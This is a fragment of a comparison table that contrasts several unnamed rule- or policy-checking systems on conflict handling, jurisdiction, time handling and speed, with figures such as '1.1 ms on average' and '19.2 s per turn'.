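| Unranked conflicts | fewest violations | duty to stand still | none shown | none described | "deny" wins |
| Jurisdiction | not tested | not tested | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Time | current state only | rule added during a run | deadlines tracked outside the logic | state after the proposed calls | order of events, no deadlines |
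| Speed | 1.1 ms on average | 16.6 ms | under 10 ms | 19.2 s per turn, including the language models | median under 1 ms in customer service |
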